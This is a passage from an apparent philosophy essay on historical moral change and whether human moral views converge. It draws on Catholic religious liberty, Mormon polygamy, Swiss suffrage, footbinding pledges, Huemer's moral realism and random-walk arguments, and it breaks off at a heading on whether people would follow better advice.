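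Popes kept opposing religious liberty long after the executions had stopped. In 1864 Pius IX repeated a predecessor's description of liberty of conscience as an "insanity" (as translated on the Catholic website Virgo Sacrata). As late as 1940 John A. Ryan, a leading American Catholic liberal, taught that an ideal state had a duty to suppress heresy. When the Jesuit John Courtney Murray argued in 1948 that it had no such duty, traditionalists attacked him, and his superiors eventually forbade him to write on the subject.

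The bishops debated religious liberty at the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965). Opponents saw it as a repudiation of sixteen hundred years of teaching. After four years of argument, the bishops approved a declaration of the right to religious liberty by 2,308 votes to 70. Noonan attributes this to their experience. Many European bishops had seen Nazi or Soviet persecution, while American bishops could point to a country where the Church had flourished without state support.

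The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965) bases the right to religious freedom on human dignity, which it says people know through both revelation and reason. It says people have a duty to seek the truth and can do so properly only if nobody coerces them. The Council presents the right as a development of older doctrine and insists that the Church always taught that no one should be forced into faith. It concedes only that Christians had at times acted in ways "hardly in accord with the spirit of the Gospel".

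That is a generous description of a policy that popes had ordered and theologians had defended. Capizzi, in *Development of Catholic Doctrine on Religious Liberty*, written for the US bishops, acknowledges the departure from nineteenth-century teaching more openly, but he still regards the change as growth in understanding. He says that teaching about political life is especially likely to be expressed differently as societies change. Believers have a reason to stress continuity, because a church that admits one serious error invites doubts about everything else it teaches. *The Legal Tradition and the Tradition of the Church* also gives the opposite argument, that people lose confidence in an authority that refuses to learn from its past.

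Noonan blames long-lived errors partly on theologians who worked within a fixed set of topics and seldom heard from outsiders. In the eighteenth century, when slavery existed across much of the world, Alfonso de' Liguori discussed only one question about it in his major work of moral theology: whether slaves captured in a just war could lawfully escape to their homes. The early defenders of religious freedom were mostly persecuted minorities and writers outside the Catholic Church, such as Roger Williams, Baruch Spinoza and John Locke. Catholic theologians, whose Church had executed heretics, were slow to learn from these defenders.

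### The Mormon renunciation of polygamy

Leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints announced in 1852 that plural marriage was part of their doctrine. Congress made the practice a crime, and in 1882 barred polygamists from voting, holding office and serving on juries. In 1887 Congress dissolved the Church as a legal corporation, authorised the seizure of much of its property and took the vote away from all women in Utah. The Church's president, John Taylor, died in hiding that year.

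According to the historian Edward Leo Lyman, in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, the most important blow came in 1890, when the Supreme Court upheld an Idaho law that denied the vote even to Mormons who had only one wife but believed in plural marriage. Opponents in Congress then set out to pass a similar law, and in May the court also upheld the 1887 act. That autumn the new president, Wilford Woodruff, issued a manifesto advising members to obey the law. As quoted by Book of Mormon Central (2021), it begins: "Inasmuch as laws have been enacted by Congress forbidding plural marriages". The Church teaches that God directed both the beginning and the end of the practice (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, *Manifesto*). A believer can accept both explanations, but it is hard to see why the revelation would have come in 1890 without the federal campaign.

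Conduct and belief changed slowly. In 1904 Joseph F. Smith, the second Church president after Woodruff, told a Senate committee that he had continued to live with his wives and have children with them. He said that breaking his covenants would be dishonourable, according to a Church essay quoted in FAIR's *Mormonism and polygamy/Requirement for exaltation*. The Church later began to excommunicate members who entered new plural marriages, and some who still believed in polygamy formed separate groups. In a 2011 Pew survey, 86% of American Mormons said polygamy was morally wrong. Part of this agreement must come from dissenters leaving and children growing up under the new rule, neither of which requires persuading anyone.

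Critics had real arguments against polygamy, including that it subordinated women. But the women themselves had limited influence on the outcome. The University of Utah's *Response to Anti-Polygamy Legislation* describes how women in Utah defended polygamy in print and at the ballot box. Some may have done so out of loyalty or because they had few alternatives. Congress took away their votes instead of investigating whether this was true.

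### Women's suffrage in Switzerland

Utah's women began voting in 1870, later lost the right, and regained it when Utah became a state in 1896. Swiss women waited much longer because Swiss men decided the matter by referendum. The Swiss case is unusually well documented because the votes show what the people with the power to decide thought at the time.

In 1929 Swiss campaigners for women's suffrage presented a petition with almost 250,000 signatures, and the government did nothing about it for decades. In February 1959, 67% of the men who voted in a national referendum rejected women's suffrage. But men in the canton of Vaud approved it for cantonal elections on the same day, and several other cantons followed during the 1960s. Opponents had predicted that politics would divide families and distract women from their homes, and voters in the rest of the country could now see whether that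 was happening in Lausanne and Geneva.

The government then embarrassed itself by proposing to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation, because Swiss women could not vote. Women's groups protested, and thousands marched on Bern in March 1969. In February 1971 Swiss men approved women's suffrage by 66% to 34%. Many men had probably changed their minds, because the number of votes in favour had nearly doubled since 1959 even though turnout was lower. The referendum results don't show whether they did so because of the arguments, the example of other cantons or the wish not to look backward.

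In April 1990, the men of the small Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden again refused to let women vote on cantonal matters. They voted by raising their hands in an open-air assembly, so each man's neighbours could see his choice. In November the Federal Supreme Court overruled them, relying on a guarantee of equality between the sexes that Swiss voters had added to the constitution in 1981. The court imposed a principle that most Swiss voters had already accepted on a canton where most men opposed applying it.

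Laws can also change well before the attitudes associated with them. American women won the vote nationwide in 1920, but Gallup found in 1937 that only 33% of Americans would vote for a well-qualified woman for president. By 2019 the figure was 94%. A new right to vote tends to last, because politicians who want to abolish it must face the voters who would lose it. Utah's women lost theirs because Congress, which they did not elect, could remove it.

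### Making complaints heard

Social movements can bring complaints to people who have no reason to look for them. But the people a practice harms may first have to recognise that they have a complaint. In 1975 women in Ithaca, New York, compared their experiences of leaving jobs because of their bosses' sexual advances, and activists among them settled on the term "sexual harassment". Each woman already knew what had happened to her, but together they could show that it was a common wrong. Lawyers could then argue that it was a form of discrimination, and the US Supreme Court agreed in 1986.

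Interviews about female genital cutting show how hard this first step can be. In infibulation, its most severe form, the cutter removes the external genitals and closes most of the opening. Infibulated women in Sudan told Hanny Lightfoot-Klein that their urination was "normal". When she asked how long it took, they said it normally took about 15 minutes. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, points out that girls were infibulated before puberty and nearly everyone around them had been too, so they had nothing to compare their experience with.

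Some complaints remain hidden because people fear what would happen if they tested their beliefs. Some Nigerian groups believed that a baby would die if its head touched the clitoris during birth. A mother could discover that this was false only by doing something she thought would kill her child. Mackie calls this a belief trap. Campaigners can help people out of it by showing them healthy families elsewhere who do not practise female genital cutting.

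### Bicchieri's account of social norms

People may continue a harmful practice even after they give up a false belief. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains why in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group when enough people prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is that they expect enough others to follow it. The second is that they believe enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. These others are the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to the person deciding, such as neighbours or possible in-laws.

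Someone who refuses to torture prisoners even when all his colleagues do it has a moral conviction in Bicchieri's sense, because his refusal doesn't depend on them. A mother who dislikes footbinding but binds her daughter's feet so that the girl can marry is following a social norm. We can't tell the two apart by watching people conform, so we have to find out what they would do if their expectations of others changed.

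A whole village may follow a rule that most of its members privately reject, largely because each assumes that the others support it and fears their disapproval. An observer would see complete agreement, so shared behavior alone does not show that moral views have converged.

### Why arguments did not end footbinding

Chinese families began binding girls' feet when the girls were about six to eight. They bent the toes under and wrapped the foot tightly so that it would be only about four inches long. Binding caused years of pain, and perhaps one girl in ten died. Mackie thinks the practice began at the imperial court, partly to control concubines, and spread as lower-status families competed to marry their daughters into higher-status ones. By 1835 it affected 50% to 80% of women, depending on the place.

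China's Manchu rulers tried to ban footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847, but both attempts failed. Prominent scholars condemned the practice throughout the nineteenth century with no visible effect. Families expected their sons' brides to have bound feet, and one missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought the custom useless but felt obliged to follow it so that their daughters could marry well.

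Mackie compares the problem to changing the side of the road on which people drive. Sweden switched from left to right in 1967, and it could do so only because everyone switched at once. He uses a diagram by the economist Thomas Schelling to show how a smaller group can start such a change. A made-up example gives the idea. Let *x* be the share of other families whose daughters have natural feet, and suppose the two choices are worth this much to a typical family:

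value of binding = 4*x*

value of natural feet = 10*x* − 3

Binding becomes more valuable as fewer families do it (as *x* rises), because bound feet are then a rarer mark of status. Natural feet gain value faster, because more families will accept a bride who has them. If everyone else binds, binding is worth 0 and natural feet are worth −3. If nobody else does, binding is worth 4 and natural feet are worth 7. The two choices are equally good at the tipping point of 50%.

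Now suppose a campaign persuades everyone to value binding 1 point less and natural feet 1 point more. If everyone still binds, binding is worth −1 and natural feet −2, so each family keeps binding. But the tipping point has fallen from 50% to about 17%, so if 30% of families have already agreed to stop, the rest now do better by joining them.

The reformers' pledge could produce that initial group. In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their Chinese converts and borrowed the idea of a public pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Parents promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise was essential because it meant members' daughters could find husbands among other members' sons. Making the pledge public also helped, because a family that broke it would lose honour. Reformers founded a national society for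 the non-Christian elite in 1895, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

Footbinding then collapsed quickly. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must describe girls growing up around each date, since many older women with bound feet were still alive in 1919. The new republican government banned the practice in 1912, and this time the ban worked in many places, probably because expectations had already begun to change.

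The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the societies did much to end footbinding. Almost none of the rural women in her research remembered hearing the societies' message. She argues that families bound girls' feet where girls could do useful work sitting down, such as spinning, and stopped when factory goods made that work less valuable. Mackie replies that rural people may have copied elites whom the societies had influenced. Mackie also argues that economic change does not easily explain why footbinding vanished so completely while other customs about women changed unevenly, with parents still arranging over half of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938. Both explanations could be partly right. If footbinding had become less useful to households, fewer families would have needed to pledge before the rest followed.

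### Public pledges against genital cutting

Mackie found the same gap between opinion and intention among 110 Somali university students surveyed in 1980. Among the women, 60% wanted to abolish female genital cutting, yet 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. The figures for men were 58% and 50%. More information about the medical dangers would have been of little use to parents who already opposed the practice but believed their daughters could not marry without it.

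Mackie predicted in a 1996 article that public pledges could help end female genital cutting in Africa. Two years later he learned that villagers in Senegal, beginning in Malicounda, had devised such a pledge without knowing about his article. Mackie reports that nearby villages discussed the idea for some time before making their own pledges. Those discussions let parents learn that others also had doubts, and the public declaration gave them reason to expect others to stop. He told UC San Diego, in *It Takes a Village or 10*, that parents cut their daughters out of love and "will stop because they love them". On this account, the pledge let parents act on the love they already had for their daughters and did not require them to adopt a new basic value.

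In some places, cutting depends less on what neighbours do. Charles Efferson and colleagues reported in 2015 that, across 45 communities in Sudan, families that cut their daughters often lived alongside families that did not. If families were only matching one another, nearly all or nearly none in each community would have cut their daughters. Where parents have their own religious or moral reasons for cutting, a pledge by their neighbours may not change those reasons, and campaigners will have to answer them.

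Laws alone have also had mixed results. Colonial bans on female genital cutting in Sudan and Kenya provoked a political backlash. But *National Politics as International Process* argues that African governments' policies against the practice strengthen the impression of an international consensus, which encourages activists to work in those countries. A law can thus change expectations even where police rarely enforce it.

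### Which processes respond to reasons

Under federal pressure, the Mormon Church faced ruin whether or not its arguments were good, and Idaho punished people for a belief without having to show that it was false. Coercion may still be justified, as it was when governments freed slaves.

Pressure to match one's neighbours can likewise spread harmful customs or end them. Egyptian Christians who moved to Sudanese cities took up infibulation because the people around them practised it, and competition for good marriages spread footbinding before it helped end it. A public pledge could bind families to a cruel custom as firmly as to a humane one. Arguments have more influence on the people who start a pledge, because they must decide to change before it is safe to do so. Once the tipping point has passed, others can join without having considered the arguments.

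Catholic theologians and Swiss voters had to be persuaded, so a good objection had a better chance of changing the result. But the theologians heard more from lenders than from heretics, and the Swiss voters of 1959 were all men. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer argues more optimistically that social movements, new knowledge and experiments in living tend to push societies towards moral improvement, and that institutions preserve the gains. But institutions can preserve mistakes just as well. The Catholic Church taught for some sixteen centuries that rulers should suppress heresy, and its superiors were still able to silence a critic in the 1950s.

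## What best explains past moral change

Over the last three centuries, people in much of the world turned against slavery, judicial torture, religious persecution and the legal subjection of women. Petitions, pledges and court rulings explain how particular practices ended, but not why so many of these changes went in the same direction. Philosophers disagree about whether people were discovering moral truths, adapting to new conditions or changing their views by chance.

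### Huemer's argument

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that people's moral views changed because they were discovering moral truths.

1. Over many centuries, societies across the world have moved in one coherent, liberal direction.
2. Explanations that leave out moral truth cannot account for this movement.
3. The truth of liberal values does account for it.
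4. So liberal values are probably true.

Huemer uses "liberal values" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects each individual's dignity and opposes needless coercion and violence. He thinks nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, while most people in the past were not. For example, Alexander and Peter earned the title "the Great" largely by conquest, and Aristotle described capturing slaves as a kind of hunting. In 1804 Vice President Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton, a former US treasury secretary, in a duel over disparaging remarks. Huemer lists nine subjects on which attitudes have become more liberal, including war, execution and colonial rule, and finds it hard to think of any on which they have become less so.

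For the second premise, Huemer rejects several debunking explanations, which explain why people hold a moral belief without giving any reason to think it true. He argues that genes change too slowly to explain moral change. Racial segregation lost its respectability in the United States within a few decades, and there is no sign that racists had begun to have fewer children than other people. He also rejects the idea that people inherit a tendency to become more liberal when they are rich and safe, because aristocrats were rich and safe and still oppressed everyone else. Culture can change faster than genes, but he thinks cultural explanations rely too much on coincidence. If industry made slavery unprofitable, separate causes must have made women's suffrage popular and war look less glorious, and all these causes happened to favour the same outlook.

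In his own explanation, Huemer assumes that people can grasp some moral truths by thinking, much as they grasp mathematical truths, but that emotion, self-interest and upbringing often mislead them. He thinks a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than the rest. They notice one of their society's errors but usually keep most of its other beliefs. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century that the state should tolerate other religions but not atheists, because he thought atheists' oaths were worthless. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents, and many are writers or leaders with unusual influence, so their society's views shift a little. People who grow up with Locke's toleration can then see that it should cover atheists too.

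Huemer argues that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, then the injustice of slavery made its abolition likely. He does not think that injustice acts as a physical force.

### Objections to Huemer

The changes were less independent than Huemer's argument requires. Many early American campaigners for women's rights had worked against slavery and borrowed antislavery language. Independence movements learned from one another, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, after a war that had affected most of them. Once people accept that nobody is born to rule another, they can apply the idea to slaves, wives and colonies in turn, and the resulting changes will fit together whether or not the idea is true.

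His point about aristocrats also overlooks that a society's wealth can have different effects from a person's, as the economist Robin Hanson observes in *Testing Moral Progress*. Rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, for example, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. So the behaviour of rich people in poor societies is weak evidence of what happens when a whole society becomes rich. Hanson thinks rising wealth explains changes in values much better than the slow discovery of moral truth does.

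Sauer, who believes in moral progress but not in moral realism, asks why liberal values spread so recently, when people have been able to reason for a very long time and some argued against prejudice long before 1700. Huemer can answer that small steps take centuries to add up, as they did in science. But he also says the trend accelerated in the last two centuries, and to explain that he would probably have to mention printing, schools or wealth, which could then be most of the explanation.

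Sauer prefers an account by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. The medieval Church's marriage rules, including its bans on marrying cousins, weakened the clans on which Europeans had relied. He argues that over centuries, people without strong clans became more analytical, fairer to strangers and readier to join voluntary associations, and that liberal institutions grew from these habits. Henrich's account would explain these events even if there were no moral truths, though a realist can reply that the same habits may also have made people better at recognising such truths.

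Sauer also questions which values would remain once people removed their biases. Huemer distrusts values that look like products of evolution, such as hostility to outsiders, but concern for fairness and dislike of violence probably have evolutionary origins too. If such an origin discredits a belief, it discredits the beliefs liberal reformers started from. If it doesn't, Huemer loses one of his reasons for distrusting the older values.

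Sauer calls moral convergence a myth because he thinks people agreed on the basics from the start. In one survey, 25,863 people from 44 countries rated the importance of ten values, including benevolence, security and tradition, and people in every country endorsed all ten. Sauer argues that realism should lead us to expect much more disagreement, since physicists believe things that most people in history never imagined. But people can share general values and still disagree about how to treat one another. Slaveholders and abolitionists both accepted the Golden Rule, yet their views on slavery started far apart. Those views later moved closer together, which is convergence even if the two groups had always agreed about much else.

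Even real convergence may have little to do with truth. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, so rational, informed people would probably settle today's disputes too. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that views can converge for reasons other than good reasoning, so a realist needs separate evidence that people converged for the right reasons. The Mormon renunciation of polygamy shows why that evidence is necessary.

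### Nagel on reasons that history makes available

Huemer compares ethics with science, where people discover what was already true, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. Thomas Nagel is also a moral realist, but he thinks the comparison fits only some moral progress. In *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023), he argues that a moral truth must rest on reasons that the people it applies to can recognise, and that history affects which reasons they can recognise.

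According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel counts the end of slavery as a discovery. Anyone who resents being dominated, and can see that others would object too, already has what they need to see that slavery is wrong. He thinks the case for freedom of expression and religion, by contrast, depends on modern ideas about what makes a government legitimate and how far individuals should be independent of the state. People in a feudal society, in his view, could not have grasped these ideas, however well they reasoned.

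Human rights are another example. Nagel doubts that ancient Greek philosophers could have formed the idea of rights that protect individuals across state borders, because they did not live in a world of nation-states. He concludes that it was not yet true that people had such rights. Setiya (2023), in *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, wonders what difference it makes to put it this way. We could instead say that the Greeks had human rights all along, but that we can't blame them for failing to recognize those rights.

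The choice makes little difference to whom we should blame, but it matters for convergence. If history makes some moral claims true, two societies with different histories could both reason well and reach different truths. Worldwide agreement on human rights would then depend partly on the spread of modern states.

Nagel's distinction between moral reasons that were available at a given time and those that were not is hard to apply in practice. In the ancient world, Ashoka and Lactantius both favoured religious toleration. Nagel could answer that neither had the modern liberal argument for religious freedom. Still, some good reasons for toleration were evidently available long before liberal states existed.

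### Three rival explanations

In their essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe three ways values could have converged without anyone getting closer to the truth, each with different implications for the future. There may have been one big wave of liberal change that could easily have gone differently. Industrial and post-industrial economies may favour liberal and egalitarian views, perhaps because societies that hold them grow richer. Or global trade and the danger of war may have given countries a reason to conform.

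| Explanation | Why liberal values spread | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of moral truth | Reformers noticed errors and persuaded others | More progress, even where nobody profits from it |
| One contingent wave | Societies that held them happened to become powerful | No particular direction, and perhaps a different wave |
| Needs of industrial economies | They helped societies to prosper | Change in another direction if the economy stops rewarding them |
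| Pressure to conform | Shared values made trade easier and war less likely | Agreement for as long as the pressure lasts, on whatever view is dominant |

On the first of these accounts, modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised before Europe, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. The economic explanation offers little reassurance if advanced AI makes human labour worthless, because liberal values might then no longer make a society richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how far democratic values have spread by noting that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two centuries ago. But a dictator who stages an election is probably responding to pressure rather than acting on democratic convictions.

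Each of these explanations gives a single cause that could affect many issues at once, so none needs the string of coincidences that Huemer objects to. But each explains some cases better than others. The abolition of slavery fits the idea of a contingent wave fairly well, since one powerful country did so much to spread abolition. The widening gap between Canada and Hong Kong in attitudes toward homosexuality counts against a simple economic explanation. Pressure to conform can explain why weaker countries copied stronger ones, but not why the stronger ones held liberal values in the first place.

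The explanations are also compatible with each other and with Huemer's. Reformers might discover that slavery is wrong, and their view might then spread because a powerful navy enforces it. In that case, past moral change gives only limited reason for optimism, because a moral truth that nobody powerful has an interest in spreading could remain a minority view indefinitely.

### The hindsight problem

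If we measure past values by their distance from our own, even aimless change will look like steady improvement. That appearance therefore doesn't establish that values moved in some direction, which every explanation so far assumes.

Suppose a society's view on some issue is a point on a line, and each century it moves one step left or right at random. After four centuries there are 16 equally likely sequences. Six bring the view back to where it started, eight leave it two steps away, and two leave it four steps away. The average squared distance is (6 × 0 + 8 × 4 + 2 × 16) / 16 = 4, and its square root, 2, is a measure of the typical distance. In general, the typical distance after *n* centuries is √*n* steps.

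| Time | Typical distance from today's view |
|---|---|
| 16 centuries ago | 4 steps |
| 4 centuries ago | 2 steps |
| 1 century ago | 1 step |
| Today | 0 steps |
| 1 century from now | 1 step |
| 4 centuries from now | 2 steps |

Past values would seem to approach ours century by century, although nothing was drawing them here. Luck could hide this pattern on a single issue, but it would be clear in an average over a hundred unrelated issues. People in 1600 would have seen past values approaching their own in the same way. The calculation also predicts that our descendants' values will move away from ours just as our ancestors' values seemed to move towards them.

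*Whither Moral Progress?* considers the reply that we don't have to regard ourselves as the summit of morality. We can imagine that later people will be wiser than we are about chimpanzees, for example. The essay concedes that being able to imagine this doesn't prove that past changes were improvements. A commenter proposes a better test, counting how often views reversed direction. In a random walk, each step has an even chance of reversing the one before, so in sixteen centuries we should expect seven or eight reversals. A view that moved the same way in all sixteen would be very hard to explain by chance, because the odds against it are 32,767 to 1.

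Most of the changes on Huemer's list are much more recent than that. With one random step per century, a view has a one in four chance of moving the same way for three centuries in a row. The probability that nine unrelated issues would all do so would be about 1 in 260,000, and we could rule out chance. But Huemer's nine issues were closely related, so the true probability is much higher.

We also need to choose the issues before looking at how they turned out. A list of changes that liberals admire will look coherent to liberals. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone who thinks it is good to create more happy lives has reason to regret the shift to smaller families. They estimate that the US would now have over a billion people if its birth rate had never fallen below four children per woman. They also mention the huge growth in imprisonment, which is hard to describe as a move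 away from coercion.

### Telling learning from drift

Agreement between societies that had no contact with each other would be better evidence of learning. If ten such societies each took one of two sides at random, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 1 in 512. But if nine of them had copied the first, their agreement would not be evidence of learning. Neither the thinkers of the Axial Age nor the early abolitionists worked in isolation.

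Even independent agreement could have a cause other than truth. Large states face similar problems, such as feuds and corrupt officials, and may adopt similar rules to deal with them. To rule this out, we would want to compare societies that are isolated from one another and also differ in size, wealth and form of government. Few such comparisons are possible now that almost every society is in contact with the rest.

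We could also look at people who know both sides of a moral question well. If opinion is merely drifting, then among 1,000 people on each side who come to understand the other side's experiences and arguments, about as many should switch one way as the other. If 300 switch one way and only 30 the other, something besides drift is influencing them. Anderson's evidence about escaped slaves is similarly one-sided, because there was no matching movement into slavery. It is good evidence about what living under slavery was like, though slaveholders who knew both systems often preferred the one that benefited them.

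A convert's sense of discovery is much weaker evidence. Sauer quotes the philosopher Bruce Waller, who traced his concern for animals to seeing *Bambi* at an impressionable age and thought he would have been a contented meat-eater if he had seen *Rambo* instead. Conversions to worse views can also feel just as convincing.

Even when moral opinion moves steadily in one direction, the cause can be something other than the correctness of the new view. In Strimling's model of public opinion, views that are easier to defend gain ground whether or not they are correct. The most informative converts would therefore be people who had nothing to gain from changing sides and had heard good replies to the arguments for their new view. Some British abolitionists came close to this. Clarkson owned no slaves, studied the trade in detail and reached a conclusion that committed him to years of hard work.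 Cases like his make pure drift an unlikely explanation of abolition, but moral realists and anti-realists can both accept them. An anti-realist would say that Clarkson worked out what his existing values implied.

### Progress without moral truth

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that moral progress consists in solving problems and doesn't require a fixed goal. He thinks morality began as a remedy for what he calls altruism failures, when members of a group ignore one another's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks such failures endangered the small groups in which early humans lived, because they led to conflict and made cooperation harder. Groups that learned to follow rules did better. As societies grew, they faced new problems and needed more complicated rules. Kitcher calls this "progress from" problems, as opposed to "progress to" a goal. Sauer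 notes that things can improve without becoming more true, as wheels have since prehistory.

Kitcher considers a situation a moral problem, at first sight, if a person or group resents it, and a solution justified if everyone affected would endorse it in an ideal conversation. One of Sauer's objections concerns ancient rules under which a man whose daughter had been raped could have the rapist's daughter raped in return. Sauer agrees that punishing only the rapist was progress, but finds it unclear what problem the change solved. Kitcher can answer that the rapist's daughter had every reason to resent the old rule.

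Other objections are harder to answer. For example, forcibly sterilising all teenagers would solve the problem of teenage pregnancy, but it would not be moral progress. Amanda Roth, who defends a similar account, replies that a real solution must not create worse problems, and that what counts as a solution depends on people's background values. But then we need to know which background values are good, a question the account was supposed to let us avoid.

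Buchanan and Powell argue that an account based on cooperation can't explain why it was progress to recognise the moral standing of those who have little to offer and pose little threat, such as severely disabled people and animals. Sauer suggests that families love their disabled members and will campaign for them. That is plausible for disabled people with families, but it doesn't explain the case of animals.

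Heng thinks that seeing moral history as problem-solving neglects conflicts between values. When people act on one value, they often sacrifice another, which creates unexpected difficulties. For example, if a young woman is free to leave her village and does, her parents may have nobody to look after them. Kitcher could call this a new problem, but people who rank freedom and family differently may not agree on what would solve it. Kitcher's account therefore gives some reason to expect societies with similar problems to adopt similar rules, but much less reason to expect a single morality.

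Sauer rejects both moral realism and the problem-solving account, yet he is more confident than Kitcher that history has a direction. He thinks social change is biased towards improvement, although there is no final state that every society must reach. He explains this bias by cultural evolution. Each generation passes on some practices and drops others, and Sauer argues that those that survive tend to serve legitimate human interests. For example, people in a growing society have to cooperate with more strangers, which gives them a reason to offer outsiders fairer terms. Sauer compares moral values to headlights, which show only a short stretch of road but can guide a driver through the whole journey.

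This bias has exceptions. For a long time, the growth of societies seems to have made human sacrifice more common. Sauer can reply that the largest states later gave it up, and that he is describing a tendency, not a law. But the more exceptions he allows, the less we can learn from his theory about any particular century.

Sauer also needs a standard for judging whether later practices are better, and the widely shared values he cites can supply part of it. Almost everyone who has ever been tortured wanted it to stop, so we don't need specifically modern values to call the decline of torture an improvement. This partly answers the hindsight problem, but it helps less when shared values conflict or when people disagree about whose suffering matters.

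### Relativist and postcolonial critiques

The philosopher Jesse Prinz denies that a society can replace its values with morally better ones. He is a moral relativist, so he thinks moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture's values. He calls a change in those values "moral conversion". The new values look better to the converts because people always judge by the values they hold, so even random changes in values would look like progress.

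Prinz allows that a change can be an improvement by standards he considers outside morality, such as consistency, stability and well-being. The abolition of slavery could be such an improvement. Kitcher and Sauer would probably regard several of these standards as moral, so part of the disagreement is about what to call them. A relativist can also criticise a society for failing to live up to its own values, as American abolitionists did when they quoted the Declaration of Independence.

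Some critics object that relativism leaves people unable to guide reform or to say that abolition was morally better than slavery. This consequence is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that relativism is false. A more effective reply is that the members of a culture rarely all share the same moral values. Enslaved people belonged to the society that enslaved them, and most of them did not share their owners' view of slavery. Prinz would have to explain why the owners' values, and not theirs, determined what was morally true in that society.

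Postcolonial critics are more concerned with how people have used the idea of progress. European thinkers ranked other societies as backward, and empires used the ranking to justify conquest. The sociologist Aníbal Quijano adds that Europe's modern prosperity relied on unpaid labour, silver and crops from the Americas. In *The End of Progress* (2016), Amy Allen argues that reasoning is always entangled with power. She still hopes for improvement, but thinks people should begin by examining how history has shaped their own outlook and becoming less certain that it is the right one.

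Defenders reply that most current theories treat progress as local and reversible, so they do not justify ranking whole civilisations. They can add that people in the colonies, such as the Haitian revolutionaries, used ideas of equality and self-government against their rulers. Allen's own proposal relies on some idea of progress, because it assumes that humility is better than arrogance.

Her critique still gives us a reason to check whose point of view an account of moral change takes. Huemer writes that the British Empire collapsed because the British had a conscience, not because they lacked the power to defend it. But Britain was nearly bankrupt after the Second World War, and in the 1950s it held tens of thousands of Kenyans in detention camps while trying to suppress a revolt. Conscience may have helped end the empire, since some British politicians and journalists exposed what was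 happening in the camps. The Kenyans who rebelled, however, already thought colonial rule was wrong.

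## Whether further reflection would bring people together

People who disagree about ethics today might agree if they knew more and thought for much longer. The inference to convergence depends on this in its fourth and fifth steps, which are that reasoning leads people to the same views wherever they start, and that it will continue to do so. History provides little direct evidence, because nobody has reflected with complete information and unlimited time. So philosophers have to ask what could lead different people to the same view.

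### The case for optimism

Much moral disagreement begins as disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because one expects it to pressure frail patients into dying. Good evidence from countries that allow euthanasia could settle their dispute. People also make mistakes in reasoning that they would admit if someone pointed them out. If most moral disagreement came from these two sources, people would tend to agree more as they learned more.

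Advanced AI could speed up moral reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that human brains may be so badly suited to philosophy that our best philosophers resemble dogs walking on their hind legs. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI eventually to reason about ethics better than any human can. They imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought.

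MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that a surprising number of people they talked to were very optimistic. Some, including anti-realists, thought that even a world with a single ruler would have a good chance of turning out nearly as well as possible, because the ruler would work out what was best and then want to bring it about.

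The two philosophers doubt that reflection would lead to "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence, in which most people with power both find the correct moral view and act on it. They also assume that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so a single moral mistake could lose most of the value a future might have had. Someone who rejects that assumption can hold that a good future requires much less agreement.

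### What present agreement is worth

Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any aim. Suppose one person thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, and another thinks that a life goes well when you get what you want. Both will support curing diseases. Forethought's essay predicts that they will agree less as technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. The first person might want to put minds into constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider nearly worthless. A participant in *Dialogue*, a 2026 online exchange about whether there is a natural concept of good, is similarly sceptical and thinks that people's moral intuitions and moral systems both fail badly outside everyday experience.

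Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up far apart, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are close after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Forethought models this divergence as a random walk. If two people start with the same view and each takes one random step per period, they are typically 14 steps (√200) apart after 100 periods, and the typical gap keeps growing for as long as they reflect.

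This result holds only if nothing pulls the walkers towards any particular place. Suppose that in each period both first move a tenth of the way towards the correct view and then take their random step. Even if they start 100 steps apart, after 100 periods they are typically only about three steps apart, and the typical gap stays about that size. So the comparison with walkers explains how small differences could become large, but gives no reason to think that they will.

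There is some sign that reflection brings people's moral views closer together. People who think hard about a moral question often reach a new view that they could defend to their earlier selves, and many of us trust the judgment of those who have thought longer than we have. But we mostly notice this among people who share our culture and ways of arguing. Those similarities could explain it, in which case it would be weak evidence that people with very different starting points would also converge.

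### Whether people would follow better advice

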